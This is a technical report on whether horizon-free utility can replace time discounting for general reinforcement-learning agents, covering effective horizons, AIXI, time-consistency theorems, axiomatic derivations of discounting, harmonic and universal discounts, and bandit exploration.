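# Horizon-free utility for general reinforcement-learning agents, and whether it can replace time discounting

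## Why an agent with no known end date needs a rule about time

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can, where the reward is a number the agent receives after every action. In a run of a thousand steps, we can compare ways of acting by adding up the rewards each one earns. If the agent may run forever, these totals can be infinite, and comparing them no longer separates good ways of acting from bad ones. Designers usually solve this by fixing a date after which rewards don't count, or by giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Both methods require someone to choose a number. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of ideal agents, and several of his students and co-authors have looked for ways to avoid that choice.

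### The agent and its environment

Their field, general reinforcement learning, assumes very little about the agent's world. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, gives the standard set-up. At each time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. For a robot, the actions might be motor movements and the observations camera data, with a human supervisor supplying the reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. For every finite history, a policy assigns a probability to each action the agent might take next. An environment assigns a probability to each percept that might follow a given history and action. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every history.

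Most work in reinforcement learning makes the strong assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Theorists often also assume that the agent can always return to an earlier state. General reinforcement learning makes neither assumption. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an environment in which the first action irreversibly determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 at every later step. When an agent can't always recover from its actions, no typical stretch of its life can represent the whole, so it becomes important to decide how much of that life to count.

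The value of a policy is the expected utility of following it in a given environment, starting from a given history. In the simplest case, utility is the sum of rewards up to some last step m, so the value at step k is the expectation of rₖ + … + rₘ.

### When both sums are infinite

If one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and another earns 2, their totals after m steps are m and 2m. The second policy is ahead at every m and is clearly better. But if the agent never stops, both totals are infinite, so the undiscounted sum cannot rank them.

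This pair is easy to rank without an end date, because the same policy is better for every possible end date. Now suppose a steady policy earns 1 per step from the start, and an investing policy earns nothing for 100 steps and 2 per step after that. After m steps (for m above 100), the totals are m and 2(m − 100), which are equal at m = 200. The steady policy is better over a lifetime of 150 steps and much worse over a lifetime of 1,000. Without an end date, both sums are again infinite, but here the better policy depended on that date, so the agent needs another rule for choosing between them.

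### A lifetime or a discount

The first remedy is to keep an end date by declaring a lifetime of m steps, so that the agent maximises the expected sum up to step m. With finitely many actions and percepts, the best policy always exists, and a finite search will find it if the environment is known and computable. Hutter says he kept m finite mainly because the limit might not exist as m goes to infinity.

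People rarely know an agent's lifetime in advance. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that how long they let a system run often depends on how well it performs. He adds that an undiscounted sum of rewards weights early and late reward equally, which is tolerable over a finite lifetime but can be catastrophic over an infinite one.

The second remedy is a discount function: a sequence of weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, …, none of them negative, with a finite sum. The reward of step t counts γₜ times. Write Γₖ for the weight that remains from step k on, that is γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + …. For a given sequence of rewards the normalised value at step k is then

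Vₖ = (1/Γₖ) Σ γₜ rₜ, summed over all t ≥ k,

and where chance plays a part the agent maximises the expectation of this quantity. Dividing by Γₖ turns the sum into a weighted average. A constant reward of 1 has value 1, a constant reward of 2 has value 2, and the easy pair is in order again whatever the weights are. A fixed lifetime is a special case, with weight 1 for every step up to m and weight 0 afterwards, so both remedies belong to one family.

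By far the most common choice is the geometric discount, γₜ = γᵗ for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. At first sight it contains no horizon at all, since every future reward keeps some weight. Hutter calls this an illusion, and the effective horizon shows why. In his 2006 definition it is the smallest number of steps h after which at most half of the remaining weight is left, so that Γₖ₊ₕ/Γₖ ≤ 1/2. (Leike puts an arbitrary fraction ε in place of one half.) For the geometric discount Γₖ = γᵏ/(1 − γ), so the ratio is simply γʰ, and solving γʰ = 1/2 gives

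h = ln(1/2) / ln γ.

With γ = 0.99, this comes to 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. Half of the total discount weight falls within the next 69 steps, and 99 per cent within the next 459. The formula doesn't depend on the agent's age k, so the horizon is 69 steps whether the agent is new or has been running for a million steps. Raising γ to 0.999 lengthens the horizon to 693 steps.

At the start, the steady policy has value 1 and the investing policy has value 2γ¹⁰⁰. The agent therefore invests only if γ¹⁰⁰ exceeds one half, which means its effective horizon must be longer than 100 steps. At γ = 0.99 the investing policy has value 0.73 and the agent rejects it; at γ = 0.995 it has value 1.21 and the agent chooses it. The environment is the same in both cases, and the designer may have seen little difference between 0.99 and 0.995.

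The same problem arises outside this artificial example. Hutter observes that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. The length of a horizon in real time also depends on how often the agent acts. Sixty-nine steps take about seven seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, and about ten weeks for a system that makes one a day. A value of γ is therefore a claim about how much of the future matters, and that claim changes whenever an engineer changes the time between decisions without adjusting γ.

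Despite this, the theory still uses geometric discounting. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which presents an agent for general environments, starts from a fixed γ, defines an effective horizon from it, and treats other discount sequences as a generalisation.

### AIXI and the choice it leaves open

The choice of horizon is easiest to see in AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, because AIXI leaves the designer almost no other choices. A designer ordinarily has to specify at least which kinds of environment are possible, but AIXI considers every computable environment. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives each environment ν a starting weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a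 thousandth of the weight. The weighted sum of all the environments' predictions is the universal mixture, written ξ. (Some of the programs stop predicting after a finite history, so the probabilities sum to a little less than one, which the literature calls semimeasure loss.) After each percept, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the percept, divided by the probability the mixture gave it. Environments that predicted well gain weight and the others lose it. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ.

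AIXI cannot be built, because neither it nor the measure of intelligence based on it is computable, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes. Theorists use it as a standard for comparing real agents. Hutter reports that the predictions of ξ converge to those of the true environment along the history the agent experiences, provided that environment is computable. Experience therefore tends to correct a poor initial guess about the world. It does not correct a poor choice of horizon, because percepts change the weights on environments, while the horizon is part of the objective, which observations leave unchanged. An agent with an effective horizon of 69 steps can learn that an investment pays off after 100 steps and still keep declining it.

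Hutter describes a "parameter-free theory" in his abstract, but concedes in the article that "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model lies in the horizon function. He considers a geometric discount as a solution, and grants that it is right if the agent survives each step with a known probability γ. In general, though, it replaces the arbitrary lifetime m with an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1 − γ), and any other damping of future rewards also introduces a time scale. Letting γ approach 1 brings back the difficulties of an infinite lifetime.

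The horizon is not the only significant arbitrary element in AIXI. Leike proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice of starting weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically, so the choice of programming language used to measure program length, which Hutter had treated as a detail, is also significant. It is less clear how much the choice of horizon matters. Hutter thought it possible that any sufficiently large and simply described horizon would do, such as 2 to the power 2¹⁶ steps, but he thought it equally possible that the choice would be a central problem for any system that plans.

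### What a horizon-free objective would have to deliver

In this report, an objective is horizon-free if its designer chooses neither a cut-off date nor a discount rate. Hutter's candidates include horizons that lengthen with the agent's age and limits in which the horizon goes to infinity. Any candidate has to perform the four functions that the lifetime and the discount performed.

A rule about time must rank policies in every environment the agent might face, including those where the plain sum of rewards is infinite. Treating all infinite totals as equal is not enough, since the agent would then be indifferent between a reward of 1 per step and 2 per step.

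An optimal policy must also exist. Leike notes that one exists in every environment if the agent uses a discount function, rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. Without discounting, there can be no optimal policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an undiscounted utility under which the agent should take a particular action at some point, but always does better to take it one step later. Every policy that acts is therefore worse than one that waits longer, and a policy that never acts is no good at all. Settling for a policy that comes close to the best achievable value tends to reintroduce a time horizon. In an example from Hutter, the agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k for first acting at step k, so to get within 1% of the upper limit, it must wait until step 100.

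The agent's plans must then be consistent, so what it prefers later should agree with what it planned earlier. A window of fixed length that moves with the agent violates this requirement, although chess programs use such windows and Hutter allows that they can work in practice. Suppose an agent has a window of two steps and the reward just described. At step k, acting at once brings (k − 1)/k, while waiting one step and then acting brings k/(k + 1), which is more. So the agent plans to wait one step and then act. At the next step the same comparison favours waiting again, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. A discount function as defined above avoids this because the weight γₜ is tied to the calendar step t and does not change as the agent ages. The geometric discount is consistent even if the agent restarts the count at every step, since all the weights then change by the same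 factor and their ratios stay the same.

The last requirement is that no time parameter comes from outside, either explicitly as a number of steps or implicitly through a constant such as γ that determines one. A fixed lifetime and a geometric discount both supply a ranking, an optimal policy and consistent plans, but they fail this requirement. A replacement is of interest only if it meets all four.

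### The other meaning of "horizon-free"

Searches for "horizon-free" mostly turn up a different idea, a guarantee about learning speed in tabular reinforcement learning, where MDPs are small enough to list state by state. The agent plays K episodes of H steps each in an environment with S states and A actions, and the total reward of an episode never exceeds 1. Its regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy it used. Older regret bounds grew with H. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with a regret bound that does not depend on H. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound was √(S⁹A³K). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reduced it to √(SAK) + S⁸A³,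 whose leading term matches the best that any algorithm can achieve. With ten states and five actions, the added term is more than ten billion. Because regret cannot exceed 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative until the agent has played more episodes than that.

In all of this work, the horizon H is still part of the problem, but the bound on the learner's total error no longer depends on it. The agent maximises the sum of rewards up to step H, and then a new episode begins from a fresh starting state. An agent in a general environment, however, has a single lifetime with no restarts and has not been told H.

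## The case for keeping a discount function

A geometric discount gives an agent a ranking of policies, an optimal policy and consistent plans, and its only drawback is that someone has to choose γ. A defender of discounting can reply that this drawback is minor. If the weights have a finite sum and stay tied to calendar steps, the agent gets these benefits in every environment, including ones its designer did not anticipate.

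### What a finite sum of weights guarantees

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a discounted total can't exceed the sum of the discount weights, which is finite, so every policy has a finite value. Two policies that act alike for the first n steps can differ in value by at most the total weight after step n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to act during those n steps. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) uses these facts to prove that an optimal policy exists.

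Their proof requires the expected value still to come after step t to shrink to zero uniformly across all policies, which is a slightly weaker condition than a finite sum. Summable weights meet this condition in every environment. If every step has weight 1, the condition holds only in environments where the rewards fade away. This is probably the strongest argument for discounting when the environment is unknown, because something has to stop the distant future from dominating the sum, and the designer can control only the weights.

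A finite sum also lets a planner limit how far it looks ahead. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 1,000 steps away carry about 0.004% of the remaining weight, so ignoring them changes a normalised value by at most that much. But a real planner sets a new cutoff at every step, so its window moves, and a moving two-step window made the agent in the previous section wait forever. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss from changing plans in this way is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next. For a 1,000-step window at γ = 0.99, the loss is below 0.01, out of a possible total of 99. The bound gives no useful guarantee for the two-step window, because each move raises the weight of some reward from 0 to 1.

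### What the discount stands for

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) mentions three uses of a discount: it expresses a preference about time, models an unknown end date, and makes learning more stable. Who should choose the discount's value depends on which use it serves.

If γ expresses a real preference for early rewards, it should come from whoever the agent serves, and no observation of the environment could show that it is wrong. But this interpretation gives little support to a constant discount rate, since people's preferences don't seem to follow one. Lattimore and Hutter point out that children plan a few months ahead, or years at most, while adults think about retirement.

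If γ stands for the chance of surviving each step, its value is a fact that the designer could estimate or the agent could learn. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that with a known, constant hazard rate λ, the probability of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), which equals γᵗ if γ = e^(−λ). An agent with a 1% chance of dying at each step should therefore use γ = 0.99. However, an agent that already models its own survival doesn't need a separate discount, and adding one would count the risk twice. AIXI may be such an agent, since *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that some authors interpret its semimeasure loss as a chance of death. Treating γ as a survival probability also gives no reason to discount for an agent that really could run forever, since its γ would be 1.

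The remaining possibility is that γ is a mathematical convenience, and an engineer should set it to whatever works best. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that for several learning algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages the learner from fitting noise in limited data. *POMRL* (2022) separates the discount factor used for planning from a higher one used to evaluate the result. When the agent's model of the world is inaccurate, planning with the lower factor can produce a higher return, even when that return is measured with the higher one. This is a good reason to discount when planning, but it doesn't settle the value of the higher discount factor, which defines the objective.

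### Preference reversals and the time-consistency theorem

Many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward delayed by τ the weight 1/(1 + κτ), reproduces this pattern, for example when τ is measured in weeks and κ = 1.

| Weeks until the $20 | Present value of the $20 | Present value of the $50, three weeks later | Choice |
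|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.13 | 0.31 | $50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 0 | 20 | 12.50 | $20 |

Someone with these preferences plans for almost three years to wait for the $50, then changes their mind in the last week without learning anything new. With a geometric discount, the comparison is always between 20 and 50γ³, so the choice never changes.

Lattimore and Hutter identify exactly which discounts avoid such reversals, a result they first published in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). They let the agent use a different set of weights at every age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to the reward of step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

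d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the weights may change with age only by a common factor. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that the ratio between the weights of two dates changes as the agent ages. The agent's choice between a smaller early reward and a larger late one will then flip if the ratio of the rewards lies between the old and new ratios of the weights. In the example above, the later date has 98% of the earlier date's weight when both are three years away, but only 25% when the earlier date arrives. The ratio of the rewards, 20/50, is 40%, which lies between the two.

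If an agent applies the same function of delay at every step, only geometric discounting is time-consistent, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. But an agent that ties its weights to calendar steps can use any sequence of weights and stay consistent, including one whose effective horizon grows as the agent ages. Consistency is therefore no special reason to prefer a constant discount rate.

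Hyperbolic weights can be consistent. Fedus and colleagues, following earlier work by Peter Sozou, show that these weights arise when an agent is uncertain about its hazard rate and has an exponential prior over it. If the agent survives to step k and updates its beliefs, its remaining weights are all multiplied by the same factor, 1 + κk, which the theorem allows. Its preferences reverse only if it restarts the hyperbola at every step without updating on its survival. Plain hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, though, so they do not guarantee an optimal policy.

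An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game has an equilibrium under the same condition that guarantees an optimal policy, but it may have several. With the two-step window, for example, one equilibrium has the agent act immediately for a reward of 1/2, while another has it wait one step for 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as a further reason to use consistent weights.

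### Whether rational preferences lead to a discount

So far, the argument for discounting has been that it is useful. A more ambitious argument would derive it from axioms about rational preference. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) attempts this with seven axioms about "prospects", each a starting state paired with a policy to follow from there.

Four of the axioms come from the standard theory of expected utility developed by von Neumann and Morgenstern:

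- Asymmetry: the agent never strictly prefers each of two prospects to the other.
- Negative transitivity: if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.

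The other three concern behaviour over time:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: the agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same process from the same state.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two continuations the same way before and after the action that leads to them.
- Horizon continuity: following one policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching, as n grows.

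From these axioms, Pitis derives a reward R(s, a) and a positive discount γ(s, a) for each state s and action a. The utility of taking action a and then following policy Π is

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state. The axioms don't make γ(s, a) the same everywhere, and Pitis gives an example in which it can't be. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. It can step down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path forever has utility 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. From the middle path, stepping down at once has utility 80, and doing so after one more step has utility 70. From the high path, going straight down to the low path has utility 70, and starting the descent one step later has utility 60.

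With a fixed γ, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, and for a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. The value of repeating a step forever is its reward divided by 1 − γ, so the middle path is worth 10 more than the high path for any γ. But in the original utilities, the high path is worth 50 more. All the utilities can be matched if γ varies, with 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 for the other moves.

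The discount for some actions can exceed 1. Suppose an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and the discount for trying is 1.2. The plan to stay high until it slips and then step down to the low path has a finite utility of 182.5, because the agent almost certainly slips eventually.

Pitis proves that for any fixed discount factor γ below 1, some reward function gives the optimal policy and its utilities correctly, though it may rank worse policies incorrectly. But constructing that reward function requires knowing the best achievable utility from every state, so the designer would have to solve the problem before specifying the reward. The ranking errors also matter during learning, when an agent spends most of its time choosing among policies that aren't optimal.

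The axioms are also less neutral about time than they look. Horizon continuity forces discounting in the long run, and an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward violates it, because no finite number of early steps affects that average. Anyone who rejects discounting can reject this axiom. The more recent *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) starts from related axioms about deterministic plans and again derives a reward and a discount that depend on state and action.

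Pitis also assumes that preferences from a given state don't depend on the time or on how the agent got there. This can fail in a general environment, where what happens next may depend on the whole past. Pitis addresses this by grouping histories that leave the agent with the same preferences and treating each group as a state. But there may be infinitely many groups, each with its own discount.

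Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, avoid states altogether. The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over probability distributions on finite histories, and allow any environment. They keep the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, in a version that explicitly requires the agent to be able to compare any two options, and add one they call temporal γ-indifference. Let x be a single observation and action. Putting x in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utility by some γ(x) between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function with

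u(x followed by h) = r(x) + γ(x) u(h),

where the reward r(x) depends only on x.

This supports discounting less than it may appear to, since γ(x) can be 1 everywhere. The fifth axiom then says only that the agent is indifferent to which of two equally likely histories is delayed by a step. To handle infinite lives, Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if its expected total reward over n steps is at least as high for every n beyond some point. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this rule natural but "just one choice". Without a discount, the rule leaves some policies unranked. If one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the lead changes at every step. The rule also doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, since an agent that can always do better by waiting longer has no best time to act.

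The fifth axiom fails for many goals that involve the past. For example, if an agent should take different actions in two successive situations, whether the second action is good depends on the first, so no choice of γ(x) satisfies the axiom. Penalising variance in the total reward can cause the same problem. A goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit can instead violate independence. A designer can sometimes make the fifth axiom hold by including a record of the relevant past in each observation.

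Without the fifth axiom, the other four still give every finite history a utility. If we define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, the undiscounted sum of these rewards is the utility of the history. Bowling and colleagues reject this as a general solution because computing the reward may require remembering the whole history. But general reinforcement learning allows rewards to depend on the whole history, so in that setting the axioms by themselves don't require a discount.

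### Rewards beyond the horizon

The main objection to a fixed discount rate is that it makes an agent almost indifferent to anything far beyond its effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, the current reward has 1% of the total weight, while all rewards more than 2,000 steps away together have about two billionths. The agent would therefore accept a reward of 0 instead of 1 at every step after the first 2,000 if that raised its current reward by 0.0000002. It also has little reason to keep exploring, because much of what it could learn would increase its rewards too late to matter.

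Geometric discounting can handle any given task if γ is close enough to 1. Even an investment that takes a million steps to double the agent's reward needs only γ = 0.9999994. But the designer has to choose γ before knowing the environment, and, as Hutter points out, some task will always need a longer horizon.

Moving γ closer to 1 also makes the problem harder to solve. In a standard planning method for MDPs, each round of updates multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most γ. Reducing that error to 1% of its original size can therefore take 459 rounds at γ = 0.99, 4,603 at 0.999 and 46,050 at 0.9999. Moghimi and colleagues note that when the agent learns from samples, the variance of the updates also rises sharply, which makes training unstable and slow to converge.

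Small errors in the discount factor γ matter more as γ approaches 1. Pitis calculates that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, never-ending reward by more than 10%, while raising it from 0.998 to 0.999 doubles the value.

A designer could avoid some of these drawbacks by defining the objective with a γ very close to 1 and planning with a lower γ. The agent would then behave as if its horizon were short, at least at first. In *POMRL*, the best discount for planning rises as the agent gathers more data, so even an agent with a fixed objective does better if it plans further ahead as it learns.

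## The case for a horizon that grows with age

The objective itself can also make an agent's horizon grow with age. The time-consistency theorem allows any sequence of weights tied to calendar steps. If the weights fall more slowly than a geometric sequence, an agent that maximises the weighted sum looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter has proposed several such sequences, which give infinite sums of reward a finite value without a fixed number of steps.

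### Harmonic discounting

The simplest of them, harmonic discounting, gives the reward of step k the weight γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), so the first weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20. (In his 2006 article, Hutter calls this sequence quadratic and uses "harmonic" for one that falls more slowly.) To find the weight that remains at step k, split each term into a difference:

1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1).

When we add these up from i = k, each subtracted fraction cancels the fraction that follows it, and only the first one survives:

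Γₖ = (1/k − 1/(k+1)) + (1/(k+1) − 1/(k+2)) + … = 1/k.

After h more steps, the remaining weight is 1/(k+h), which is k/(k+h) of its value at age k. That fraction is one half when h = k, so half of an agent's remaining weight at age k falls within the next k steps.

Suppose the agent can take 1 unit of reward now or 3 units ten steps later. The later reward has k(k+1)/((k+10)(k+11)) times the weight of the present one.

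| Age | Relative weight ten steps later | Present value of the 3 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.79 | Take 1 now |
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.99 | Take 1 now |
| 14 | 0.35 | 1.05 | Wait |
| 100 | 0.83 | 2.48 | Wait |

With a geometric discount of 0.9, the relative weight is 0.35 at every age, so the 3 units are always worth 1.05, which is just enough for the agent to wait. If the later reward were 2.8 units, the geometric agent would never wait, while the harmonic agent would wait from age 15 on.

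Hutter likes this family of discounts because it needs no time scale chosen in advance, and he compares it to how people plan, since at age k they seldom plan for more than about the next k years. It also avoids a problem with γ, whose meaning changes when an engineer changes the time between decisions. If decisions come twice as often, an event that used to fall at step t falls at step 2t. Under a power discount, which gives step k the weight k^(−β) for some β above 1, this shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the agent's preferences stay the same. Harmonic weights are close to 1/k² except at the start, so they also leave the agent's preferences nearly unchanged.

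### Why the agent keeps to its plans

The agent's choices in the table differ with age because they concern different dates, not because the agent changes its mind. An agent of age 10 that considers the same offer for step 100 compares weights of 1/10,100 and 1/12,210. Their ratio is 0.83, the same as at age 100, so the agent plans to wait and later does wait. Normalising at age k multiplies every remaining weight by k, a common factor of the kind the theorem permits.

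An agent that restarted the harmonic sequence at every step would lose this consistency, just as the hyperbolic discounter does.

A receding cut-off is no substitute either. Hutter warns in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that an agent of age k that counts all rewards up to step k² can do very badly. If it is offered a single reward of (k − 1)/k for first acting at step k, it keeps waiting for a larger reward and earns nothing, as with the two-step window, because the cut-off recedes faster than the agent approaches it. The harmonic agent acts at step 2 for a reward of 1/2, because the weighted reward is 1/12 at that step, 1/18 at the next, and smaller at every later step.

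### The universal discount

In 2003 Hutter was uneasy about limiting an agent's foresight to a multiple of its age, and he favoured a discount with a much longer horizon. Just as AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, this universal discount gives step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. Because no program in the language is the beginning of another, the weights sum to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality.

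Most numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits, so for most k the weight is below 1/k. But some enormous numbers have short descriptions. A very short program can print 2 to the power 2¹⁶, which has nearly 20,000 digits, so that step has far more weight than most steps around it.

These exceptions make the horizon very long. Let f be any increasing function that a program can compute. A program can print f(k) by running the shortest program for k and then applying f, which takes a fixed amount of extra code. So K(f(k)) is at most K(k) + c, where c depends on f but not on k, and step f(k) has at least 2^(−c) times the weight of step k. The same holds for every step after k, so at every age k, at least a fraction 2^(−c) of the remaining weight lies at step f(k) or beyond, however fast f grows. Under the harmonic discount, only 1/k of the remaining weight lies at step k²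 or beyond, a share that shrinks to zero as the agent ages.

Hutter asserts without proof that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function f. The argument above proves this if the horizon has to contain all but some small fraction of the weight, where the fraction depends on f. It doesn't prove the claim if the horizon only has to contain half of the weight.

Because these weights jump up and down, the agent would have strange preferences. It would sometimes give up a reward at a step with a complicated number for a smaller one at a later step with a simple number. Its plans would still be consistent, but it's hard to think of anyone who would want them. No program can compute the weights exactly, either. Hutter favoured them because a designer can recover any more impatient behaviour by shrinking the later rewards, but a designer who does this is still choosing a discount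 and building it into the rewards. By 2006 Hutter was recommending the quadratic discount instead, partly because under power discounts the discounted value converges if and only if the long-run average reward does.

### The argument from exploration

A better reason for a growing horizon is that an agent with a fixed horizon may stop learning. The standard illustration is the two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers, or arms, whose payouts the agent doesn't know. The agent's regret after T steps is its expected shortfall compared with always pulling the better arm.

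In a very simple case, arm A always pays 0.5, and arm B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent believes with probability p that B is the good kind, and a single pull would settle the question. With a geometric discount, that pull is worthwhile only if

p ≥ (1 − γ)/(2 − γ),

which is about 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. An agent that starts with p = 0.005 never pulls B, so it never receives any evidence that could change its belief. If B is in fact the good arm, the agent loses 0.5 at every step forever, and its regret grows linearly with T. A higher γ lowers the threshold, but for every γ below 1 some values of p still fall short.

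For a harmonic agent of age k, pulling B now is better than pulling it one step later once p ≥ 2/(k + 4). With p = 0.005, the agent waits until about step 400 to pull B. The threshold falls toward zero as the agent ages, so any p above zero eventually exceeds it.

In ordinary bandits, where the payouts are random, an agent can start with reasonable beliefs and get stuck in the same way through bad luck. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that a simple rule maximises expected discounted reward in these problems. For each arm, the agent calculates the Gittins index, which is the guaranteed payment per step that would make it indifferent between retiring on that payment and playing the arm with the option of retiring later. It then pulls the arm with the highest index. Gutin and Farias state in *Optimistic Gittins Indices* that there is a two-armed bandit on which this rule has linear regret for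 every fixed γ between 0 and 1. If the better arm does badly at first, its estimated payout may fall so far behind that the agent never tries it often enough to discover the mistake. The agent is already maximising expected discounted reward, so the flaw is in that objective. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that the failure is specific to discounting, and credits F. P. Kelly with a 1981 proof that the undiscounted form of the rule does learn which arm is best.

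Gutin and Farias's remedy is to raise γ as the agent ages. In their first scheme, γ is 1/2 at step 1, 3/4 from step 2 and 7/8 from step 4, and 1 − γ keeps halving each time the agent's age doubles. Regret, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, then grows no faster than the cube of log T, while the best achievable rate is the square of log T. A second scheme sets γ to 1 − 1/t at step t and replaces the Gittins index with an approximation that is easier to compute. When every payout is 0 or 1, its regret matches the theoretical lower bound on growth, including the constant. In the later journal version, *Optimistic Gittins Indices* (2022), Farias and Gutin call the rising discount factor "a crucial ingredient". A fixed factor amounts to planning for a random lifetime of known average length, whereas they want an algorithm that performs well over any length of time.

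Under the harmonic discount, the ratio of each weight to the one before is k/(k+2), or 1 − 2/(k+2), which rises at a similar rate. But Gutin and Farias's algorithm applies one geometric rate to the whole future and then replaces it at a later step, which the time-consistency theorem rules out for an objective. Their results are evidence that a learner benefits from a growing horizon, but they don't establish how much regret a harmonic agent would have.

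Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* has a result for ergodic MDPs that covers harmonic weights. In an ergodic MDP, some policy visits every state again and again. If the effective horizon grows without limit and the ratio of successive weights approaches 1, an agent that plans with a weighted mixture of such environments eventually does as well as one that knew the true environment from the start.

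The proof relies on a long experiment taking up only a small share of an old enough agent's remaining weight. The agent could act at random for a while, estimate how the environment works, and use the estimate from then on. At age one million, a 1,000-step experiment takes up 0.1% of the remaining harmonic weight. With a geometric discount of 0.99, it takes up more than 99.99%, so the agent has almost nothing left to gain from the results. The theorem doesn't cover environments with irreversible mistakes, and the learning guarantees in *A Model-Free Universal AI* extend only to discounts that decay faster than a geometric one.

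### An early demonstration

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, tested several discounts in AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for general reinforcement learning. They used an MDP with a handful of states. At each of the 200 steps in a run, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move along a path that gave a reward of 1,000 after six consecutive moves and nothing before that. The agent knew the environment completely, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the discount or the planning algorithm.

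An agent that always took the small reward collected 792 in total, and one that always followed the path collected 33,000. Geometric agents always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less, always followed the path when it was 0.6 or more, and switched between the two at 0.5. An agent with the power discount k^(−1.01) took the small reward for about 100 steps, mixed the two for about 50, and followed the path from then on, collecting 15,412 in total. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change near step 100 directly to the growing horizon.

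The hyperbolic agents restarted their weights at every step, with κ set between 1 and 3. According to the conference abstract by Lamont and colleagues, they followed the path when κ was below 1.8 and took the small reward when it was 1.8 or more, but the longer version reports the reverse. At exactly 1.8, the agent planned at each of 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then set off along the path, but it never set off.

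These runs show convincingly what farsightedness and procrastination look like, but the published settings don't support the explanation for the switch. With weights of k^(−1.01), the reward of 1,000 is worth about 164 at step 1, while six rewards of 4 are worth about 10 in total, so an agent that planned perfectly would have followed the path from the beginning. Half the weight of this discount lies beyond roughly step 10³⁰, so the discount never made the agent short-sighted. The explanation for the procrastination has the same problem, because at κ = 1.8 setting off at once brings 100, while taking the small reward first brings 89.

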